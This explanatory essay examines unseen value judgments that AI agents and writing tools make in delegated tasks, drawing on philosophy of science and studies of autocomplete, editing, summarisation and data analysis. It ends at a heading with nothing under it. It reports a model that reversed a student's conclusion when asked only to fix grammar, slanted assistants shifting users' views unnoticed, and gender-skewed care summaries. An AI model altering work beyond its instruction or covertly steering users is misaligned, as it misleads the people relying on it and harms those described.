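# Value judgments AI systems make unseen in delegated work

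## What counts as a silent value judgment in delegated work

People now delegate whole tasks to AI systems, such as writing letters, analysing data, making purchases and building websites. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools (search, files, email, payment) to carry out such a task over many steps, toward a goal that a person has stated. This *instructing person* uses the result in her own name. Her instruction settles only part of what the work requires, and the agent decides the rest. Some of its choices favour one person's interests over another's, or one aim over another, without anyone having decided that they should. Such a choice is a value judgment because informed people could disagree about it. It is silent if it takes effect before the instructing person encounters it as a choice. It need not be deliberately hidden, since often neither the company that built the system nor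 the person using it ever thought about the matter.

### A letter about school lunches

In an invented but ordinary case, a head teacher has an agent with access to the school's shared drive, contact records and email. She types, "Write to the parents to say the school's lunch supplier is changing, and send it."

The agent looks for the facts and finds three reasons for the change in the minutes of a governors' meeting: the new supplier costs less, parents had complained about the old one, and the new menu has more vegetables. The agent has to put one of these first in the letter. Parents will read the change as a cut if the letter opens with the saving and as an improvement if it opens with the vegetables, although both letters would be true.

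The agent next reads the new supplier's allergen sheet and sees that the new kitchen uses sesame, unlike the old one. The head teacher did not mention allergies. A paragraph on sesame makes the letter longer and brings phone calls, but leaving it out means the family of an allergic child has to find out some other way. Then the agent opens the contact records. Eleven children have parents at two addresses, and the records software marks one parent in each pair as "primary contact". Writing only to primary contacts avoids duplicates, but the other parent then hears about the change from the child or not at all. The agent also has to decide whether to thank the old supplier in the letter, leave it out, or mention it along with the complaints. That firm sells lunches to other schools too, so criticism could lose it business.

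The agent also makes many choices that no one needs to care about. A choice is technical if one option is better by a standard that no one involved would dispute. It is trivial if no one gains or loses whichever option the agent picks. A choice is value-laden if the acceptable options serve different interests or aims.

| What the instruction leaves open | Options | Kind | What hangs on it |
|---|---|---|---|
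| Which reason leads | Cost, complaints, menu | Value-laden | The school's standing against a frank account of why |
| Whether to mention allergies | A paragraph, a link, nothing | Value-laden | Allergic children against a short, calm letter |
| Which parents receive it | Primary contacts, or both parents | Value-laden | The parent who lives apart |
| What to write about the old supplier | Thanks, silence, complaints | Value-laden | The firm's reputation |
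| How to get 400 emails past the server's limit | One batch or several | Technical | Whether the letter arrives |
| Whether recipients see each other's addresses | Open list or blind copy | Technical | Privacy, which no one here would trade away |
| The sign-off | "Kind regards", "Best wishes" | Trivial | Nothing |
| The hour of sending | Afternoon or evening | Trivial | Nothing, unless a deadline falls that night |

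The last row shows how much the labels depend on circumstance. If parents must order special meals by midnight, the time the letter is sent is no longer trivial. Even the greeting "Dear parents" matters a little to a child whose grandmother is raising her. So nobody can list the value-laden topics in advance and have the agent watch for them.

The head teacher probably should have written a longer instruction that covered the sesame, but she could not have written a complete one. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) observes that a person may find it impossible to specify every plan and sub-goal beforehand, which is why people give an agent an end and some constraints and let it work out the means. A driverless taxi would be useless if the rider had to specify every action of the drive. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) distinguishes agents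 from older software by this shift, in which the person specifies the goal instead of each operation. The agent's *discretion* is the room that an instruction leaves between acceptable ways of carrying it out. To remove all of it, a person would have to do the work herself.

### Three conditions

The letter yields three conditions for a silent value-laden choice:

1. The instruction permits several options.
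2. The options serve different interests or aims.
3. The instructing person never sees a choice before it takes effect.

The third needs the most care, because someone can read a result without seeing the choices behind it. Suppose the head teacher had asked for a draft first. She would have read a pleasant letter, noticed that it opens with vegetables, and perhaps changed the opening. She would not have learned from it that the new kitchen uses sesame or, unless the agent also showed her the list of recipients, that eleven parents were missing from that list. *Review* means examining a choice with both the relevant information and the power to change it, and a draft gives the reader the power but little of the information. The agent could have revealed the choice about recipients by asking, "Where parents live apart, should both receive this?"

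Agents seldom ask such questions, at least in the tests so far. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents working from incomplete instructions, separates unclear goals from unclear constraints. With unclear goals, agents tended to leave the work incomplete. With unclear constraints, they broke requirements more often, and they rarely stopped to ask. The school letter is a case of unclear constraints, because the goal is plain but the head teacher stated almost no constraints. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 everyday requests. The user had left some requirements unsaid, such as privacy limits and accessibility needs, but an agent could discover them by looking around. The best model passed 48.3% of the tests. Both benchmarks are good evidence that agents go ahead on incomplete instructions. But they score agents against requirements that the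 designers fixed beforehand, so they are weak evidence about how agents treat a choice with no agreed answer.

### Errors, overreach and habits

If the letter gives the start date as 1 September and the contract gives it as 1 October, the agent has made a mistake. Only one date was right, the other served no one's interests, and anyone who checks the contract will agree. If the head teacher wrote "do not mention the complaints" and the letter mentions them, the agent has disobeyed. The agent had no discretion over the date or over whether to mention the complaints.

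Overreach is harder to separate from silent value judgments. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) calls it a "boundary violation" when an agent does more than the user thought she had delegated. Its example is a student of Asian descent who asked an image tool, Playground AI, to make her headshot look more professional. The tool lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. This was a boundary violation because she had not asked for a different face, but it also involved a value judgment about what a professional looks like. That judgment was not silent for long, because she could see the result in the picture.

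American agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, offers a clearer way to draw the line. Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that a human agent has implied authority to do what she reasonably understands the task to need. An agent told to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100 may pick a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable, but spending $150 would be overreach. Choosing the courier is within her authority but is not neutral, because it puts reliability ahead of money, and another principal (the person an agent acts for) might have chosen the other way. Most of the choices in the school letter are of this permitted kind.

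A model's arbitrary habits, such as using bullet points by default or opening with a stock line, do not count as silent value judgments when nobody's interests depend on them. But being a habit is not enough to exclude a behavior, since an agent that always takes the first address in a record has no view about separated parents and still affects them as if it did.

Another objection is that people make these judgments too. A school secretary would have filled the same gaps, and no one would have remarked on it. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) address a similar objection in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. They study a narrower problem, in which a language model meets a word with several legitimate readings, such as "qualified" or "appropriate", and settles on one. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had ChatGPT screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", which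 a new law prohibited, instead of reviewing each book by hand. Gur-Arieh and her co-authors grant that people and institutions settle on one reading all the time, and that a model often has to do so to be of any use. But they see three differences. One system answers many people, so any leaning repeats at scale. More tentatively, they suggest that readers may treat a polished output as the answer, where they would treat a colleague's view as open to argument. And institutions usually settle meanings through procedures with named authors, whom others can challenge.

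The school office example supports some of this. The secretary probably knows which families have split up, and the head teacher can ask her on Monday why she wrote to the people she did. But she might have forgotten the sesame altogether. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) sensibly requires any judgment here to be comparative, specifying the baseline and for whom the result is better or worse. The three conditions don't imply that the agent chose badly.

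### Why technical work contains value judgments

Fact-checking can also involve values, though less obviously than tone and emphasis do. Suppose the allergen sheet also lists the new kitchen as nut-free, but the sheet is eighteen months old. Should the AI tell parents in the letter that the kitchen is nut-free?

Philosophers of science call the argument that applies to cases like this one the argument from inductive risk. Richard Rudner gave a compact version in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch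 of belt buckles is free of defects. Anyone would want more evidence for the claim about the drug, for moral reasons.

Let *p* be the probability that the kitchen is nut-free, *a* the harm of printing that claim if it is false, and *b* the harm of leaving it out if it is true. Printing does less expected harm when (1 − *p*) × *a* is smaller than *p* × *b*, that is, when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the two harms are equal, the agent should print the claim at anything over 50%. If a child's allergic reaction is 99 times as bad as some needless worry and a few phone calls, it should print only above 99%. The sheet supports the same *p* in both cases, but the threshold depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which the agent can't find in the shared drive.

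Rudner wrote about the final step, the acceptance of a hypothesis. Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that the same problem arises earlier, when scientists choose methods, sort data and interpret results. Her best example concerns dioxins, a family of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with dioxin, and regulators came to rely on it heavily. Pathologists have read the same liver slides from the female rats at least three times, with differing tumour counts: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. In 1990 seven pathologists using a new classification system still disagreed about some slides and settled them by majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its rules after that reading. A pathologist who calls every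 borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer and exposes the public. Calling every borderline growth malignant produces false alarms, and industry pays for stricter rules than necessary. With any given test, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Only a better test reduces both, and a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Douglas gives values an indirect role, in which they help set how much evidence is enough but never count as evidence themselves. This rules out wishful thinking, such as a pathologist concluding that a tumour is present because she wants there to be one.

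Richard Jeffrey raised the best-known objection. He argued that experts can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) is the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician is deciding whether to inoculate a child, and a veterinarian is deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. The evidence might be strong enough for the monkey but too weak for the child. A scientist who simply accepts the claim cannot serve both, but if she gives them a probability, each can decide based on what is at stake.

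Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that to announce that the probability is *p* is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He acknowledged that his position needs a satisfactory theory of probability, would be very hard to put into practice, and looks nothing like science as we know it, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confidence. He allowed that these difficulties might be fatal. I think Douglas's reply avoids the regress and is stronger for it. By the time a probability reaches the decision-maker, someone has already classified the slides, and those choices never come up for public decision. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends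 Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, because the form in which they must report already requires value judgments. Philosophers still dispute whether any of these replies defeats Jeffrey.

The dispute matters less for delegated work than it might seem. Jeffrey's remedy suits some of this work. An agent could report that the sheet is old and that the kitchen is probably nut-free, and let the head teacher decide. But his division of labour spares the scientist a value judgment because she does not act, and an agent told to "send it" does. On Jeffrey's own account, a rational action needs both probabilities and a valuation of the outcomes, and the head teacher supplied no valuation. Even if nothing in the agent resembles weighing a sick child against a phone call, the letter it sends will fit some weightings and not others.

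Inductive risk is also limited to choices about what to treat as true. Whether to write to both parents is not a question of evidence, and the interests at stake bear on that choice directly.

### Where defaults come from

If the weighting does not come from the instruction, it comes from a *default*, which is what a system does when neither the instruction nor the setting specifies something else. A default has several sources, and their effects accumulate.

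The first is the text from which a language model learns to predict the next word fragment. This text includes a vast number of books and web pages, and Riedl and Desai note that nobody holds it to any set of values. If most school letters on the web open with good news, the model will tend to open with good news. Developers then train the model further on prompts paired with responses they prefer. After that, a scoring model judges new outputs, and training makes low-scoring responses less likely. The scores derive from human judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and from another AI model in reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A rater who prefers a short, warm letter to one with an allergen list unknowingly makes the model slightly more likely to leave out the sesame.

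Developers also write rules, and Riedl and Desai report that companies have largely settled on three criteria for a model: helpful, honest and harmless. These can conflict. Some developers train models on longer constitution-style documents, which may include guidance on when an agent should ask. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that such documents are full of deliberately ambiguous principles. For example, a rule against "biased" output can't determine what the letter should say about the old supplier until "biased" is defined.

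The operator, the company that builds a product around the model, adds its own instructions in a system prompt that the user normally does not see. It also supplies the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Cheong and colleagues stress that users can neither observe nor change most of these layers. The harness alone can change how often a model asks questions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents vague instructions for running and deploying software. The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in its maker's own harness and in 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. When it hesitated in OpenCode, it mostly did a trial run that changed nothing, without asking the user. A person who finds that "the AI never asks" may therefore be describing an effect of the harness.

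Some defaults predate the AI system. Someone designed the "primary contact" field in the school's records years ago, perhaps to save postage. In *The scope of inductive risk*, Magnus (2021) considers people who apply a convention they never examined or rely on an algorithm they cannot inspect. It would be odd to attribute the built-in trade-offs to their personal values. Those trade-offs may reflect the values of an institution, or of people who left long ago, and Magnus borrows the term "value inertia" for the way old practices carry old priorities forward. In one of his examples, an engineer cuts corners to meet a deadline, and the resulting risks reflect nobody's considered values. A choice can therefore be value-laden without anyone having made a judgment, so asking what the agent "wanted" is a poor way to investigate it.

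### Four questions for any case

Four questions do better, and they apply to a spreadsheet or a grant decision as well as to a letter.

- **What did the instruction fix?** The head teacher fixed the audience ("the parents"), the news, and the fact of sending.
- **What did the system settle?** The leading reason, the sesame, the nut-free claim, the recipients in eleven divided families, and the treatment of the old supplier.
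- **Could the person have seen it?** The opening, yes, had she asked for a draft. The omissions, only by opening the same files herself. She kept formal authority, the recognised right to decide, whether or not she kept real authority, which is effective control over what happens.
- **Who was affected?** A family with an allergic child, eleven parents who live apart from the primary contact, and a catering firm. None of them gave the instruction, and none of them could tell from the letter, if it reached them, that it might have read differently.

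## Framing in drafts and summaries

*Framing* is the selection, order and wording of facts that steers how a reader judges them. Framed text usually reads like any other text, so a head teacher who reads an AI system's draft of her letter may not notice that the system chose one opening over others. How easily a person can notice framing depends on what she can compare the text with. A writer who accepts suggested phrases reads every word as it arrives, and a student who has an essay edited still has her own version. But a social worker who reads the summary of a case file often has no time to open the file.

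### Suggestions while writing

The best-known experiment on AI suggestions used technology that is now dated: GPT-3, a model OpenAI released before ChatGPT. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post on a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit. They had to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided, while 508 had a writing assistant set to argue that social media is good and 491 had one set to argue that it is bad. Whenever a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant suggested a continuation in grey, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key.

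The researchers produced the slant by having their software insert a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. The model tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the software repeated the instruction just before their latest sentence. Raters judged that 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side.

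Another 500 people then labelled each sentence of the posts. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad and 28% that it is good. Compared with the control group, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The assistants also moved answers to a survey after the task in the same directions, by about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 for the posts. Of the people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% answered that social media is good for society, against 35% of the control group.

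Haste appears to have increased the assistants' effect without accounting for all of it. Participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, so they had a reason to accept suggestions just to finish sooner. But on average they wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant, and about one in four accepted no suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues also scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). Overall, each assistant moved the average score by 0.29 from the control group's. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, ample time for five sentences. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose their own pace and the assistant made its suggestions during pauses, so some slow writers may have been slow because they were reading suggestions.

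Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose views matched it found the assistant's suggestions unbalanced. Among those whose views opposed it, 30% did, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Most participants also believed that the assistant had not affected their argument, which suggests that people can approve a text without noticing that a choice was made about which side it takes.

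One limitation of the experiment is that the researchers did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, to avoid committing them to a position. They asked afterwards what participants had believed beforehand, but the assistants had shifted those answers too.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, working with Jakesch, Mor Naaman and others from the first team, closed this gap with two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some with a GPT-3.5 assistant set to favour it (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). The assistant's users ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the control group. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Another group read the model's arguments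 as a list before writing, and the list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, so new information cannot be the whole explanation either.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with the assistant, which used GPT-4, moved from their earlier positions toward the model's, while the control group's positions did not change. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

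The researchers told some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased, and told others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. "Nothing helped," Naaman said of these attempts in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Warnings seem to work better on some other tasks. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with an AI that gave wrong recommendations on one type of sample, then classified more samples without it. Warning them that the AI could err reduced how much of its bias they adopted. One plausible reason for the difference is that a tissue sample has a right answer, so someone who has been warned can look again. A writer warned about slanted suggestions can check them only against her own opinion, which the suggestions may be shifting. Science News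 reports that Naaman's own precaution is to write down his thoughts before he turns to AI.

Dolan notes that the experiments measured only short-term effects, so they don't show whether the shift lasts or builds up with use. They also show little about ordinary assistants, because in every case the researchers chose a strong slant to find out what a slanted assistant can do. Researchers would need to give a model ordinary writing tasks, without assigning it a side, to find out which way it leans by default.

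### Edits that change the argument

Editing is a good test because the writer has already decided what to argue. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with one of five instructions ranging from general improvement to minimal edits or grammar corrections only. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own.

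The comparison used embeddings, which are long lists of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way, in many different directions. All three models moved the essays further, in much the same direction, and into a region where no student's essay lay. The shift was largest when the models were told to complete or expand the essay, but it was still substantial for grammar and minimal edits. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns. Students who revised their own drafts rarely changed their use of any part of speech by more than 5%.

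One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped the "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently enough to enjoy their advantages. The edit reversed the student's judgment, and the new sentence hardly makes sense because it gives the cars' benefits as a reason America is not ready for them.

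This is plain disobedience, because an instruction to correct grammar leaves no discretion over the conclusion. A broader instruction leaves some discretion, and the same set of essays has an example. A student who favoured self-driving cars had first listed four objections: the cars would not eliminate accidents, people would need time to learn the technology, other industries would lose money, and the system would be unable to decide what to do in some situations. GPT-5 mini, asked for a general revision, kept her conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. The revision is tidier and perhaps more persuasive, but less fair to the other side, and a student might reasonably prefer either version. She could have found the change by comparing the two, but she would have had to pick it out from many harmless ones. By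 one measure, GPT-5 mini's revisions changed the vocabulary nearly three times as much as the students' own revisions did.

A large shift in embedding space doesn't necessarily mean that an essay's opinion changed, because rewording the same argument more stiffly also causes a shift. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed conclusions and leaned toward support for self-driving cars, but their evidence for this is qualitative, and all the essays share one topic. The expert comments also covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so even a model told to fix only the grammar saw advice about the argument. That advice probably didn't cause the models' changes, since they were more extreme without it.

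*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) proposes a measure closer to what a writer cares about. It defines distortion as a systematic difference in how readers perceive the writer and her opinions. Swapping a hundred adjectives might therefore cause no distortion, while dropping one "perhaps" might cause a lot.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 55 were randomly chosen to have access to GPT-4o mini and could use it as they liked. About half of them wrote most of the text themselves, and their essays resembled the control group's. Among those who had the model generate much of the essay, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the control group. These heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet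 were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs.

The abstract attributes the rise in neutral essays to heavy use, a stronger claim than the study's design supports. The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let the model write. The editing study avoids this problem because the student and the models worked from the same draft.

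A draft can also embody a judgment about which standards matter. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, forbids its reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but a detection tool classed 21% of the 75,000 reviews for its 2026 meeting as generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as generated and one that was not, so differences between papers could not explain the result. The generated reviews gave scores a point higher on average. They put less weight on clarity and significance, and more on reproducibility and scalability. Both the detector and the model that sorted the comments can make mistakes. But a reviewer who asks for a draft review has probably not specified how much clarity should count, so the AI makes that judgment, which affects the researchers who submitted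 the paper.

### The same care record with the gender changed

Social care records can span decades, and services in Britain and the United States have begun to use language models to summarise them. The person requesting a summary specifies which record to use and perhaps the length, but the model determines which facts to include and how to word them.

Reading one summary isn't enough to judge whether it is fair. If it mentions that a woman has dementia but leaves out a fall, the omission might be sensible. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) asked what a model would have written about a man with the same needs. He started with needs assessments that social workers in one London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020. He removed records in which changing the person's gender would change the situation, such as those that mentioned a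 mastectomy or domestic violence. He then used Meta's Llama 3 to swap the gender in each remaining record, so that "Mrs Smith", who cannot get about her flat, became "Mr Smith", who cannot get about his. He discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, which left 617 pairs.

His standard is counterfactual fairness. Let *A* be the person's gender, *X* everything else in the record, and *Y* the model's output. The model is fair to a person with record *x* if, for every possible output *y*,

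*P*(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* set to woman) = *P*(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* set to man).

This is much harder to test in a paragraph than in an insurance premium. Rickman compared the tone of the summaries, how often they used words on certain themes, and how often they used each word. He tested two models released in 2024, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two from 2019, BART and T5. Using six length limits, he generated 29,616 summaries. The large number matters because a model can summarise the same text differently each time, so a difference between one pair of summaries could be chance.

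Rickman distinguishes two ways summaries can differ. *Inclusion bias* means they cover different topics. Gemma wrote that a man admitted to hospital after a fall had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while a woman with the same record had "subsequent health complications". *Linguistic bias* means they cover the same topic in different words. Gemma called a man "a disabled individual" and a woman with the same record "a wheelchair user".

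The totals for Gemma show a consistent tilt, while those for Llama 3 are nearly level:

| Words in the summaries about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

The gaps between Gemma's summaries of men and women are modest, about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health. Its use of individual words differs more. Gemma used "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex", usually of a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It more often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. It also used "despite" more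 for women, saying they were managing well despite their impairments.

Rickman checked whether the models had invented the extra illnesses and found only 18 diagnoses across all four models that were not in the original records. The differences arose mostly because the models left things out of the women's summaries.

A general idea of bias can be misleading when interpreting the tone scores. Gemma wrote more negatively about men, which would put them at a disadvantage in a job reference. In a care record it may help them, because local authorities award care according to need. A cheerful summary of Mrs Smith could lead to her losing a care visit.

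Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure. This doesn't make it fair in general, as Rickman cites other work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia articles. Rickman also used Llama 3 to clean up and gender-swap the records in the study, which might have made it unusually likely to summarise the male and female versions alike. But two models of similar size, released in the same year, behaved differently on the same task, so Gemma's gender bias was not an unavoidable result of summarising.

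The study measured wording and did not test whether it affected decisions about care, though a care manager who reads "complex medical history" may act faster than one who reads that a woman lives in a town house. Rickman expects an in-person assessment to correct some first impressions but doubts it would correct them all. The records were no longer than 500 words and came from one part of London. Both 2024 models are small and now old, and they differed so much from each other that their results cannot replace a test of the model a council uses today. Rickman published his code so that others can run such a test.

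A social worker could not have discovered the gender bias in Gemma's summaries by reading carefully. She has one summary of Mrs Smith, which may be accurate in every sentence, and no summary of a man with the same record to compare it with. She could check the original record and notice that the summary leaves out a chest infection, but she would take this for an isolated omission. The pattern shows only across hundreds of paired summaries, and it affects older women who did not ask for a summary and may never read it.

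### How often summaries change the framing

Rickman's test detects framing that depends on gender. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) looked for framing of any kind in one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. They count a summary as framed if it presents the event through an identifiable interpretive lens, for instance by selective emphasis, loaded wording or assigning responsibility. In one of their examples, the human summary reports a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. The machine's summary mentions neither the study nor donkey meat, and describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products that "contain animals".

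Three OpenAI models voted on whether each of 15,499 summaries from 27 systems was framed. Linguistic experts labelled 320 of the same summaries, and their labels agreed moderately well with the models' votes. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries the models had voted framed and 16.3% of those they had voted not framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct the totals. If the models labelled a share *q* of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is 0.778*q* + 0.163(1 − *q*). For a system with half its summaries labelled as framed, this gives about 47%.

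People framed the news too, at a rate of about 53% for politics and 31% for health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often exceeded the human rate, and in politics nearly all of them did. Small older models often framed less than people, partly because their summaries were poor and had too little structure to convey a frame. Models given extra training on the BBC summaries framed less than the same models without it, which suggests that framing depends a good deal on training.

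The comparison with people is less precise than the reported decimal places. The experts checked only machine-written summaries, so the correction may not suit human-written ones. Framed texts also tended to be longer, though length explained little of the difference. The systems tested are old, and the most capable were GPT-4 and the first Claude 3 models. The benchmark is better evidence that accurate summaries can add a frame than of how often current models do so.

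In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarise 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model classed every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's class differed from its source's in about 22% of cases. For reviews, the rate was around 15% for three of the models and 34.5% for the fourth, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. For interviews, it ranged from 22 to 26%.

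Complete reversals were rare. The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral, and in the interviews the changes went both ways between neutral and negative. Some of these changes may not be distortions. "The reviewer was pleased with the cable" is a neutral sentence, but readers still learn from it that the review was positive. The classifier can also misclassify the source or the summary, which would register as a change that the summariser did not make. Alessa and colleagues also found that summaries resembled the first third of the source more than the middle or the end, but only 4 to 8% passed the threshold for a marked tilt toward the beginning.

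### What a neutral summary could be

Every summary leaves out most of its source, so leaving something out does not in itself make a summary biased. Alessa and colleagues assume that a good summary keeps the tone of the original and does not favour any part of it. That works for many texts, but a review might praise a phone charger for two paragraphs and mention in the third that it caught fire. A summary that gave each part equal space would mention the fire last, although almost any buyer would want to read about it first. Keeping the original tone is also a problem when an interview guest is describing his own company, because the summary adopts his framing.

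Pastorino and Moosavi ask for the core event without an interpretive lens. This catches framing such as "growing scandal", but someone still has to decide what the core event is. Even the unframed human-written sentence about South African meat mentions donkey first, while a butcher might have mentioned goat first.

Rickman's standard requires only that the contents of a summary not depend on gender when gender is irrelevant. People who disagree about everything else in the record can accept that, but it is not enough, because it leaves open what a summary should include. A model that never mentioned falls in anyone's summary would pass his test. The test also doesn't cover the records he had to remove, in which gender should make a difference.

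Human writing is a useful comparison, but it is not inherently more neutral than a machine's. We can use the journalists' rate of 53% for politics to judge whether a machine adds to the framing readers already get, but not whether 53% is the right amount. Rickman has no human comparison of this kind, so we can't tell from his results whether Gemma plays down women's needs more or less than a busy social worker would.

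What a summary should contain depends on its use. A manager allocating hours of care needs to know that Mr Smith cannot cook, while a care home planning its activities would rather know that he enjoys singing. The instruction "Summarise this record" does not specify the reader, and a model that favours one reader's concerns makes a value judgment even if it treats men and women exactly alike. Editing an essay is simpler because the standard is the writer's own view, and she can explain it. A care record has no such single owner. The social worker who wrote it, the manager who controls the budget and the person it describes might each put a different fact first.

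## Analytic choices in a delegated data analysis

A single figure is harder to question than a care summary, which a doubtful reader can at least check against the file. "Staff who took the course got £15 a month more" contains no loaded words, but an analyst makes dozens of choices to get from a spreadsheet to a sentence like that. AI agents increasingly make those choices. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents, which write and run their own programs.

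An analyst must decide which cases to leave out, which differences between people to adjust for, which statistical model to fit, and how strong the evidence must be to answer yes. A competent colleague would often accept more than one option for each decision.

### One training course, three answers

In a hypothetical example, a firm offers its 200 staff an evening course in bookkeeping, and 100 enroll. A year later, the personnel manager gives an agent the payroll file and asks, "Did the course raise pay?" The file lists each person's pay rise and their department at the end of the year.

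| Group | People | Average monthly pay rise |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled, office | 60 | £130 |
| Enrolled, warehouse | 40 | £30 |
| Did not enrol, office | 40 | £150 |
| Did not enrol, warehouse | 60 | £50 |

Twenty of the warehouse workers who enrolled dropped out because their shifts clashed with the classes. Their pay rises also averaged £30.

- **Leave out the dropouts.** They never had the full course. The 80 people who finished averaged £105, against £90 for those who did not enrol, so the course raised pay by £15.
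- **Keep the dropouts.** The firm paid for their places too. The 100 people who enrolled averaged £90, so the course made no difference.
- **Compare within departments.** Office staff got bigger rises and were more likely to enrol, which flatters the course. Within each department, people who enrolled got £20 less than people who did not.

Comparing within departments hides a benefit of the course if it helped some warehouse workers move to the office, even though this comparison looks like the most careful of these. The file doesn't show where anyone worked before the course.

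The agent also needs a threshold for deciding whether the difference is significant. Analysts usually report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the course had no effect, and by convention they call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If the £15 difference had a p-value of 0.08, an agent that followed the convention would answer no, and one that used 0.10 would answer yes. How strict the threshold should be depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, which is the argument from inductive risk again.

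The manager chose the question and the data file, and the agent decided everything else. Her report might include the line "20 non-completers excluded", which sounds routine, but she would not learn from it that the benefit disappears when they are included. Excluding them helps the training company, which wants its contract renewed, and leaves out the people for whom the course was badly timed.

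### What happens when people do the analysis

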